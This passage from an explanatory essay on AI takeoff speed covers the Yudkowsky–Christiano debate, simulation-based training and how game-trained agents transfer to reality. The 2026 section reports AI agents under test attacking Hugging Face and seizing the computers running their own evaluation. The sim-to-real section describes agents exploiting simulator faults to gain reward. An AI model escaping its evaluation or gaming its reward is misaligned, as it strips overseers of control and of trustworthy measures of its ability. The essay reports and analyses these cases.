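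The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but British warships had been growing at an ever-faster rate. Extending that accelerating trend cuts the jump to 11 or 13 years. If AI progress is already accelerating, even an extremely fast takeoff might therefore contain no jump. The study is better evidence about sudden breaks than about how long a takeoff would last.

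Jumps also often coincided with sharp, lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a reason to expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

### Chimpanzees and people

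The study covers only technologies, so it leaves out Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, the evolution of the human brain. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of our brain's design but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Evolution produced that difference with what looks like a small change.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. A process can improve what it selects for gradually while other traits change very quickly. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. He considers this a simpler explanation than supposing that intelligence behaves unlike every other technology.

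Yudkowsky calls the reply an argument from ignorance, because it explains why AI might differ from evolution without showing that AI progress would be smooth. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time. If people gained so many abilities at once, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce them, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers could come across a similar change.

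This is a good argument that such designs exist, but we can't infer from it how many profitable but less general systems researchers would build on the way to one. Yudkowsky allowed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. He also found it very plausible that the first general AIs would be weaker than people. But he saw no reason why getting from there to something dangerous should take years, especially if the developer then gave the system 100 times as much computing power.

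He also thought that existing language models were taking a different route from evolution. They learned a huge number of shallow patterns, which made them useful in many areas without the deeper generality of a human mind. This route produces more of the intermediate systems that gradualists expect, though a later discovery could still add the missing depth.

### What the two sides predicted in 2021

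Christiano expected AI to grow steadily more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. At that point, he thought, AI would take about a year to double its impact, rather than weeks. If AI has been improving smoothly, its rate of progress as it overtakes people should be close to its rate just before. He asked why AI would not overtake people while it was still doubling its ability once a year, before it could double it in ten seconds.

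Christiano imagined a time when AI had doubled the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If every later doubling also took half as long as the one before, the series would be over within a year. His gradual takeoff therefore includes an intelligence explosion, but one preceded by a period in which people can see AI speeding up research.

Yudkowsky did not think this crossover was a well-defined event. He asked exactly when human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but doubted it was relevant to anything important.

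Yudkowsky and Christiano also read the history of Go differently. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had broken the trend with relatively little new technology. Christiano guessed that progress would look smooth after accounting for DeepMind's much larger spending. He argued that big gains are easier in fields where people have spent little, and that general AI will not be such a field. He put annual research spending at around $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for hardware, and expected something more like trillions before the most dramatic changes.

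If that answer is right, a gradual takeoff depends on money as well as technology. If a few companies suddenly increased their spending a hundredfold, capability could still rise abruptly. Christiano's forecast holds only if spending grows early enough that nobody can later cause a jump by suddenly spending far more, as DeepMind did in Go.

Christiano offered to bet on what would happen by 2025, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a question on which their predictions differed. Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any takeover. Yudkowsky also expected coding assistants to improve, though in jumps. His confident predictions were about the period after AI had far surpassed human ability, and he expected strange and uneven prototypes before then. He said his model seemed to rule out trillions in research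 spending and revenue, but he hoped to find an earlier event to bet on.

Early evidence could do little to settle the argument, because a useful coding assistant fits both Christiano's view and a world in which useful tools appear for several years before a superintelligence arrives abruptly. Yudkowsky complained that the events Christiano predicted could all happen without Christiano's conclusion following from them.

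Christiano still thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started. Years of unused ability would take effect at once. A long ban on automated research could cause this if developers kept improving their systems in other ways and the ban ended suddenly.

### When adoption sets the pace

Other gradualists, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give more weight to how slowly people and organisations change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. A new model may be ready in months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train staff, settle who is responsible for mistakes and reorganise its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy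 over decades, much as electricity did.

Christiano thinks the delay in deploying AI will shrink. In his view, today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so the systems in between should take an intermediate length of time. For example, a system that could learn office procedures by itself would spread faster than one that needs a specialist to fit it into each procedure.

Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the obstacles but draws almost the opposite conclusion. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Perfect machine translation would not remove legal barriers to trade or migration. If AI knew how to build houses cheaply, planning rules would still prevent their construction. He therefore expects no warning in world output before a system can bypass human institutions.

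Slow adoption supports a gradual takeoff only if AI needs people to adopt it before it can have much power. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, and they expect people to keep control over how much power AI systems get. But Yudkowsky imagines a system that acts without permission. Slow adoption also limits AI research less than it limits medicine or construction, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first.

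### Christiano in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, over three evenings in Toronto. He had led safety at the US government's main AI agency and was by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. He expected AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automated AI research. This could soon lead to billions of AI agents that were better than the best humans at almost everything and thought much faster.

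In an interview from the same period, quoted in the newsletter thezvi (2026), he said the clearest mistake in his past predictions was underestimating the speed of AI, which had moved "way faster than I anticipated". He gave a substantial chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

AI's recent strong performance on research tasks in computer science and mathematics had moved him, as had recent evidence from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. That figure already included the effects of diminishing returns and limited computing power.

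His main precedent in the second lecture was mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments. But it attracts far more investment, and automating it is a major goal of the leading companies.

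The comparison is only suggestive. A mathematician can check a proof without training a model, while an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. Christiano is also comparing a burst of results in one field with a sustained acceleration in another. BetaKit reports that he saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, and thought it reasonably likely to continue for another ten years before slowing.

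Christiano still describes nearly the same mechanism as he did in 2021. AI first helps with research, the help becomes large enough to measure, and the extra progress produces systems that help more. He also still expects weaker versions of dangerous events to come first. Earlier in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano said this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

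Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. But the timing matters a great deal to whether a takeoff counts as gradual. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output during 2028, there would be no time for output to double over a four-year period first. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even if every system had been only slightly better than the last.

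The intermediate systems would also come months apart, leaving governments and companies little time to learn from one before dealing with the next. Christiano now thinks developers should probably slow down. He said in the interview that if superintelligence came within a year, there would be "very little chance" of a transition that looked smooth.

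## The case that virtual-world training shortens the path

One reason to expect a gradual takeoff is that AI may have to learn in real time. Training in virtual worlds might reduce that delay. Supporters hope it could shorten the path to general AI, the path from there to superintelligence, or both. When the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for it in 2007, he expected people to speed up the learning. Later versions of the argument rely on fast computers instead.

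### A parrot with thousands of teachers

Goertzel, who ran Novamente, a company trying to build general AI, argued in *Post-Embodied AI* (2004) that an AI does not strictly need a body but would be much harder to teach without one. A system that knows only text can connect the word "apple" to other words, but one that can see, grab and taste apples also learns many facts that people rarely put into words, such as how the stems curve and how bitter an unripe apple is. Prepositions are even harder to teach without a body. Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic, had 14 definitions of "in", and Goertzel thought none quite captured what people learn from seeing thousands of things inside other things.

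He also thought that handling objects teaches a mind to plan and reason, through habits too subtle for programmers to write down. Robots could provide this practice, but robotics projects tend to get stuck on engineering problems. A simulated body avoids those problems, although virtual worlds are much less detailed than the real one.

Conversation could teach an AI too, but Goertzel suspected that conversation alone would be painfully slow. Online virtual worlds could speed it up because they were full of people. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) reports a 2007 talk in which he called virtual worlds "the golden path" to general AI. He developed the idea that year in an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, the article proposed putting talking parrots into Second Life, an online world where people meet as animated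 characters. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits and a built-in motive to use language correctly, and it would learn by talking to thousands of players. Virtual babies could explore the same world and ask questions. They would have far more teachers than human children do, though they would lack the inborn biases that help children learn.

Goertzel offered the parrots as an alternative to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's route to general AI, which was to scan human brains, emulate them on computers and learn from the emulations. He thought the parrots might lead to general AI sooner.

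Suppose that 5,000 players each spend an hour a day with the parrots, and that the parrots pool what they learn. The parrots together get 5,000 hours of conversation a day, about as long as a small child is awake in a year. But every conversation happens at human speed, so Novamente would have to attract twice as many players to double the amount. Faster processors would not help, because a parrot that thought a hundred times faster than a person would spend nearly all its time waiting for people to finish their sentences.

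An AI could also learn little else from the virtual worlds of 2007. Goertzel told UgoTrade that their physics and chemistry were too simple for experiments in artificial life, and that their strength was social. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), which summarizes another of his talks, adds that a shared virtual world would let many AI researchers work together. ("Singularity" was a common name for the upheaval that superintelligence would bring.) His proposal was therefore mainly a way to reach general AI without robots or brain scans. It gives little reason to expect a fast takeoff afterwards, because human teachers would then be the slowest part of the process.

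### Worlds that make themselves harder

In later versions of the argument, automatic scoring replaces the human teachers, and thousands of simulated worlds run at once, faster than real time. For this to shorten the path, general ability must come from acting and observing the results, and the slowness of real events must be what limits its development. Simulation must avoid that slowness while teaching skills that also work in the real world. Somebody must also build enough worlds for the agents to keep learning.

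*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) sets out an ambitious plan of this kind. Researchers usually try to build general AI by inventing the parts of a mind one by one and later working out how to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the parts itself, by searching for neural network designs, better learning methods and environments in which to train agents. He considers the search for environments the least understood of these tasks and probably the hardest.

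Clune's historical evidence comes largely from fields such as computer vision. Researchers spent decades writing programs by hand to detect edges and textures, but from about 2012 systems that learned everything from images overtook those programs. Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself, including in choosing what an agent should practise.

The virtual worlds have to change as the learner improves, because an agent in a fixed world learns only what that world requires. An agent that plays Go against itself keeps getting better at Go, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry.

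Clune and his colleagues had built a small example called POET, in which a simulated robot crosses obstacle courses. POET started with an easy course. Once the robot's controller crossed it well enough, POET made a slightly different copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It tried the existing controllers on the new course and kept the course only if it was neither too hard for all of them nor too easy. A copy of the best controller then trained on it. POET could also move controllers between courses, and a controller from another course often ended up doing much better than one that had stopped improving there.

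POET could vary only hills, gaps and stumps. Agents would have far more to learn from a program that could generate any world, but the program could also produce endless worlds that were difficult in uninteresting ways. Clune suggests rewarding the generator for a world if agents trained in other worlds learn it faster than untrained agents do and still have something to learn there. He admits he does not know what the right reward would be, or how to keep the generated worlds relevant to ours. One option is to restrict the worlds to realistic physics.

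He also has an unusual answer to the transfer gap. He argues that if simulated training produced general AI, developers would not need special techniques to carry its skills into reality. The AI's ability to learn would have to carry over, but its particular skills might not need to. Once in a robot, it would learn to move around our world from a small amount of real experience. The slow and wasteful part of the process would happen in simulation, but it would produce a very sample-efficient learner, much as evolution produced people.

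This answer assumes that virtual worlds can produce general AI. Clune relies on evolution, which shows that a simple process without foresight can lead to general intelligence. But evolution ran for billions of years in the real world, with its chemistry and weather. Nobody knows how much of that detail a simulation could leave out, or how much computing power the rest would need. Clune accepted that his plan might need orders of magnitude more computing power than existed in 2019. He still thought it more likely than the usual approach to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain.

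### What text has already supplied

Developers soon found another way to make AI more general, which was to train large language models on text. These models became useful across far more subjects than any agent trained in a virtual world. A language model can write a poem, solve a physics problem and suggest a diagnosis without ever having had a body. This breadth is the main objection to the claim that general ability comes from acting.

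Goertzel wrote in 2004 that the internet already contained the common sense an AI needed, but that a system needed common sense to understand the text. One of his examples was the sentence "Ben just gave Izabela the red ball". An AI should infer that Izabela now has the ball, but his own system could do so only if it already had a general rule about giving. Language models have since learned to make such inferences by predicting text, without being given separate rules.

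One possible explanation is that text records other people's experience. A model can learn that a hot stove burns by reading what someone wrote after touching one. If so, models do not need virtual worlds for breadth, and supporters of virtual-world training have to show that direct experience adds something text lacks.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, a leading figure behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue for training AI on its own experience. They concede that text gave AI "a sweeping level of generality" that earlier agents lacked. But they think imitation can take a system only to about the level of the people it imitates, because no human text contains a theorem that nobody has discovered. They also argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong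 system. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, which can get harder as the agent improves.

AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, is a clear example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker is an ideal virtual world because it runs at computer speed and any proof that is valid inside it is also valid outside, so there is no transfer gap. Few subjects outside mathematics have anything comparable.

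Silver and Sutton argue more for learning from experience than for simulation. They place the "era of simulation" in the past, before language models. Its agents mastered games such as Go and StarCraft II but did not progress to open-ended real-world problems, where success is not precisely defined. They want future agents to learn from long streams of real events. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep for months and be scored on the person's resting heart rate. If an expert scored the advice instead, the assistant could never discover a better treatment that the expert underrated.

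This plan still includes simulation. The assistant could build a world model to predict how a person would respond to its advice, and correct the model whenever the person responded differently. It could then try out many suggestions in the model before making one, which would reduce the number of real trials it needed.

Silver and Sutton also give a historical reason for staying in contact with reality. An AI trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might think about physics in Newton's terms, and it would need new observations to get beyond them. The same problem applies to simulators. An agent in a virtual world built entirely on Newton's laws can practise for a million years without finding evidence of quantum mechanics or any other sign that those laws are wrong. It may still discover valuable consequences of the laws that the programmers had missed, as AlphaGo's successors discovered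 new strategies within the rules of Go.

If Silver and Sutton are right, text can supply much of the ability needed for general AI, while experience matters most for surpassing human ability. Faster experience would then shorten takeoff more than it would hasten its start. Investors appear to take the idea seriously. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at around a billion dollars, citing unnamed reports.

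### How much time simulation could save

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each in a virtual world at ten times normal speed. Together, the copies gain 100,000 days of experience, or about 274 years, every real day.

Each copy, however, lives through only ten of those days. Copies can pool what they learn, which works well for a short task such as picking up a cup. But if an agent has to see a ten-year project through to learn how to manage one, at least one copy has to live through all ten years, which takes a year at ten times normal speed. Long experiences are therefore much harder to speed up than the daily total suggests.

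The value of the 274 years also depends on sample efficiency. If the agent needs 10,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, it learns only as much from those 274 years as a person would from ten days of practice. Because the training takes one day, the agent still learns ten times as fast as a person.

Computing power sets another limit. The imaginary cluster in the hard-takeoff argument could run 200,000 copies at human speed. Running 10,000 copies at ten times that speed would occupy half of it, and the company would still need computing power to simulate the worlds and update the agent.

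Even with unlimited computing power, some learning would have to happen in reality. Let p be the share of the original learning time that simulation can replace, and let s be how many times faster that share then goes. The whole process speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, suppose a skill takes 100 months to learn in reality and simulation can replace 90 of them, so p is 0.9. At ten times normal speed, those 90 months shrink to 9. The other 10 months don't change, so the total is 19 months and the agent learns about 5.3 times as fast. At a hundred times normal speed, the total is 10.9 months and the speed-up is about 9.2. However fast the simulator runs, the agent still needs the 10 real months, so the speed-up stays below 10.

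| Share that simulation can replace (p) | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 100 | Speed-up at s = 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | Just under 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 990 | 1,000 |

Once simulation is reasonably fast, simulating more of the task helps far more than simulating it faster. If p, the share of the task that is simulated, is 0.9 and the simulation runs at 100 times normal speed, the overall speed-up is 9.2. Running the simulation at 100,000 times normal speed increases that only to about 10, while keeping it at 100 times and raising p to 0.99 increases it to about 50.

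With a proof checker, p is close to 1 for formal mathematics. Drug development is at the other extreme, because people have to take the drug and researchers have to wait for the effects. Silver and Sutton suggest that delays of this kind may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

A transfer gap lowers p, because the agent has to repeat some of its learning in reality. If it has to repeat a third of the 90 simulated months, real-world training grows from 10 months to 40. With simulation at a hundred times normal speed, the overall speed-up falls from 9.2 to about 2.4.

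Developers can also run the real part alongside the simulated part, which saves some time but doesn't raise the ceiling. They can raise it, at a cost, by dividing the real trials among many robots or laboratories where those trials can run at the same time.

Clune's argument also challenges the formula's assumption that the real months are fixed. If simulated training produces an agent that learns ten times as much from each real trial, the 10 real months become 1. With simulation running at a hundred times normal speed, the total then falls to 1.9 months, a speed-up of about 53 times. The case for virtual worlds is therefore much stronger if practice in simulation improves the general ability to learn. A better learner may need fewer drug trials, but it still cannot shorten a two-year trial to a week.

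### Before general AI and after it

Faster learning before general AI would make takeoff start sooner, but not necessarily make it faster. Developers who had already exploited simulation fully would have less to gain from it later. If they had neglected it, the first general AI might improve quickly because a lot of easily generated experience would still be untapped.

How much simulation helps in this period also depends on what counts as general AI. Copies of office software might be enough to train a system that does most desk work. But if general AI has to include judging a leak as a plumber would, an agent also needs virtual worlds that simulate pipes and water realistically, or practice in real kitchens.

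Once general AI exists, it could help build its own virtual worlds and would probably learn more from each hour in them. A thought experiment from an online discussion of takeoff suggests why more time might still not be enough. In it, the mind of a 12-year-old is uploaded to a virtual world and copied. The copies have 1,000 years of subjective time, without ageing, to absorb the whole internet and then produce new ideas of value to the world. At 10,000 times normal speed, this would take about five weeks.

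The person who proposed this imagined copies of their own younger self and thought the copies would probably fail. Copies of the same person at 19 might well fail too, but they would have some chance of enormous success. The difference would be whether they could plan flexibly, divide up the work sensibly and change course when they learned something new. The proposer saw no obvious reason why the results should improve gradually between those ages. There might instead be a threshold of maturity below which copies would waste the centuries and above which they would keep getting better at learning.

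Compounding could produce a gap that large. If one learner's ability grows by 1% per subjective year and another's by 0.5%, and neither slows down, then after 1,000 years the first will have improved about 21,000-fold and the second about 150-fold. Similarly, a general AI might gain little from a vast amount of simulated time, while a slightly better successor might gain a great deal.

This is an intuition about people, and the proposer acknowledged that the change might be gradual. Constant growth for 1,000 years is also a generous assumption, since good ideas may get harder to find. The uploaded child spends those years with material that people have already written, so the copies, no matter how mature, could not look up the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

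If simulation works well, it weakens the argument from real-time feedback for a soft takeoff. It could strengthen the argument from limited hardware, because simulated experience uses computing power. It also leaves Christiano's argument about intermediate systems intact, since developers could first sell agents trained in slightly worse virtual worlds.

Clune thought a sudden jump was possible. A researcher might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power, go to bed and wake up to find that the experiment had taken off. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he warned that the first person to succeed might not realise it until afterwards. This jump would come on the way to general AI. Whether it continued to superintelligence would depend on how much the new system could still learn without waiting for the real world.

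AI research may not be an ideal subject for such a system, even though nearly all of it takes place on computers. The slow steps are often the training runs, some of which last for months. To skip them, a simulator would have to predict how a new model would turn out without training it.

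## What agents have learned in virtual worlds and what carries over to reality

Virtual worlds can shorten the path to general AI only if agents learn general skills in simulation and those skills work outside it. Researchers have mostly tested the two requirements separately. The agents with the widest range of skills have operated only in games, while robots trained in simulation have usually learned a single task.

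### From one game to many

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In the version DeepMind published a year later, it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing six.

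OpenAI Five learned in a similar way, but in Dota 2, a much messier game in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. When OpenAI introduced the system in 2018, it was playing about 180 years' worth of games a day. By April 2019, when it beat the world champions, it had played about 45,000 years' worth. Even then it could play only a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

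Neither system could use its skill anywhere else, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) explain that agents of this kind can cope with new maps and opponents but can fail completely when the goal changes. Their team at DeepMind therefore built XLand, a 3D playground in which a program generates the games as well as the maps.

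An XLand game gives each player a goal made of simple conditions. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else to keep the opponent in view. In hide and seek, a simple case, the seeker scores every moment it can see the hider, and the hider scores every moment it stays out of sight. The agent receives its goal as an input, so one network can play any of the games. The program also varied the terrain, the lighting, the positions of objects and the other players. It never varied the controls or the basic physics, and objects came in only three colours and four shapes.

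The training process, like Clune's POET, kept selecting tasks that suited the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues removed only this selection, the agent's score near the bottom of its range fell by about 65%.

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, although none of those tasks had appeared in training. This is a low bar, because meeting the goal for only a moment earns some reward. On separate hand-written tasks, including capture the flag, the agent collected at least 65% of the best possible reward. In one of them, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could never occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply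 tend to move things around when it is stuck.

Half an hour of extra training could greatly improve the agent's performance on a new task. That half hour contained 100 million steps, or about five months of continuous play at normal speed. Training was quick because the simulator ran fast, but the agent still learned very little from each hour of play.

### Learning to learn quickly

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried to fix this weakness. Its agent, AdA, practised in a new version of XLand with hidden rules, which it had to discover by experimenting. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear.

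Each attempt lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then reset, but the agent remembered what had happened. Over a vast number of tasks, training rewarded agents that used their early attempts to find the rules and their later ones to exploit them. After training, the weights in AdA's network stayed fixed, so everything it learned about a new task had to go into its memory.

AdA could solve new tasks within minutes. The team found that it adapted about as fast as trained human players on 30 tasks it had not practised. This somewhat supports Clune's claim that slow, wasteful practice in simulation can produce a learner that needs little new experience.

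AdA's range is harder to judge. Its world allows more than 10^40 tasks, but all of them involve moving simple objects around a room to satisfy a formal goal. The team did not test whether it could learn in a different kind of world, where an experiment might mean asking somebody a question or waiting a week.

### Adding a language model

SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, starts with a small version of the language model Gemini, whereas AdA started from nothing and could not read or speak. SIMA 2 watches the screen and works the keyboard and mouse, as a person would (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). For most of its game training, it imitated recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. The team mixed in ordinary text and images throughout this stage so that the model would keep its other abilities. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning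 on tasks that a program could check.

In the games it had practised, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and almost as often as experienced players with the same time limits. But some limits were as short as three seconds, and people often failed just because they ran out of time.

The tests in unfamiliar games are more informative. In the building game Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use menus it had never seen. ASKA is probably the better test because it came out only in 2024, whereas the internet is full of text and pictures about Minecraft.

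People who were new to these games also did badly. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. The figure of 26 out of 50 counts kinds of task, not successful attempts, so we can't compare it with the 19%. People also learned the games within two or three tasks, after which the team no longer counted them as beginners.

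The agent could improve too, though more slowly. In ASKA, one copy of Gemini proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored videos of the attempts out of 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts, with no further human demonstrations. At first, it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours.

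Gemini supplied both the training scores and the scores in this result, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. A second test makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. When people directed the trained agent through a new game of ASKA, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

### Worlds made by prediction

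Companies license or build games one at a time, so an agent that learns only from games will eventually run short of new ones. A world model can generate new worlds from a description. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for instance, turns a line of text into a scene that a user can walk through, according to the company's announcement (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The model generates 24 frames a second, predicting each one from the earlier frames and the user's latest action.

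The model keeps no separate map of the scene. If an agent turns away from a house and then turns back, the house will be the same only if the model can still use the frames that showed it. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) treats this purely generative design as a fundamental difficulty. Small mistakes also build up, because each new frame depends on frames the model has already generated.

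Google has given different figures for how long Genie 3's worlds stay consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed that the worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. According to TechSpot, Google later said at a conference for game developers that the first release had kept a world consistent for only a few seconds, and an improved version for about a minute. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reported that its scenes last up to two minutes, twice the earlier limit. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still lists objects that change or drift over time among the model's faults, along with poor simulation of several agents interacting.

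Researchers can get more accurate physics by modelling a single game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this for Minecraft with a system called Dreamer 4. They tested its world model by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Some of the older models they tested generated large buildings after the player had placed a few blocks.

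| World model | How far back it stays consistent | What a person can do inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1 second | None of the 16 Minecraft tasks |
| Oasis, large version | 1.6 seconds | 5 of the 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of the 16 |
| Genie 3 | About a minute | Move around, with few other direct actions |
| Genie 4 | Up to two minutes | Explore, and change the scene by typing |

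The times are only roughly comparable. For the Minecraft models, they are the length of past video the model takes into account, while for the Genie models, they are Google's own figures for how long a scene stays consistent.

Dreamer 4 also shows that an agent can learn a skill inside such a model and then use it outside. The model first learned to predict what happens next in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, the agent practised by trial and error entirely inside the model's predictions. It entered the actual game only for the test of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long and set in a new world.

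The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7% of the thousand episodes. Experienced people take about 20 minutes on average to find one. Another agent, which started from a vision and language model and imitated the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues also tested their agent before its imagined practice and found that the practice helped most with the hardest steps.

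An agent can learn a 20-minute task in a model with a memory of 9.6 seconds because each imagined run starts from some moment in the recordings and covers only a short stretch. The agent also learns to estimate how much reward will come after the stretch ends. The researchers gave it the sequence of smaller tasks that leads to a diamond, so it did not have to work out the overall plan.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, similarly assesses the model as slower to run than earlier ones in the series, but accurate enough that the agent needs no real play mixed into its imagined practice. However, the real experience has to come first. The 2,541 hours of recordings amount to 106 days of continuous human play, all from the one game in which the agent would be tested.

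Future models may need less of this data. Video is plentiful, but recordings that include the player's key presses are scarce. When Hafner and colleagues trained a model with the key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it responded to actions 85% to 100% as accurately as one trained with all of them, depending on the measure. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of Minecraft where it had seen only video. If this holds for ordinary web video, a model could learn how the physical world behaves mostly from video, with only a few recordings of a robot's own movements.

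The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 inside a more general model, Genie 3. The agent practised in generated city scenes, mostly by finding its way to particular objects, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on nearly all of these tasks and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. The team calls this the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, an idea that Clune, a team member, proposed in 2019. The skill that carried over was mostly navigation, and Genie 3 generated both the cities and the landscapes, so anything it gets wrong about the physical world will probably be wrong in both.

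### How skills get lost outside the simulator

Incorrect physics is one cause of the transfer gap between simulation and reality, because the agent then practises in a slightly different world from the one it will work in. A simulator may have the wrong value for the friction of a fingertip or the delay before a motor responds. It may also omit things, such as dust on a camera lens, a cable that tugs on the robot's arm or the way a cloth folds.

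An agent can widen the gap between simulation and reality by exploiting errors in the simulator, because training rewards a high score whether it comes from skill or from a fault. In a hide-and-seek game OpenAI published in 2019, the simulator let players push a box while standing on it, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls.

Learned world models have the same problem. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent discovered movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In one version it survived for about 2,090 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the actual game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then added more randomness to the model's predictions, which made the trick unreliable. The new agent survived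 for about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the actual game.

### Training for a whole range of worlds

Domain randomisation applies this idea to robots. Engineers can never measure every property of the real world exactly, so they train the agent on a range of values that should include the real one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineers list everything they are unsure of, such as weights, friction, motor strength, delays, colours and lighting.
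2. They choose a plausible range for each item.
3. At the start of each practice run, the simulator picks a new value from every range, without telling the agent.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to do well on average across all these worlds.
5. The engineers run the agent on the real robot. If it fails, they look for something they left out or a range they made too narrow.

In symbols, θ stands for the numbers inside the agent, ξ for one set of physical values and P for the ranges. Training looks for the θ that maximises

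E over ξ drawn from P of R(θ, ξ)

where R is the reward and E means the average. To the agent, reality should then be just one more ξ.

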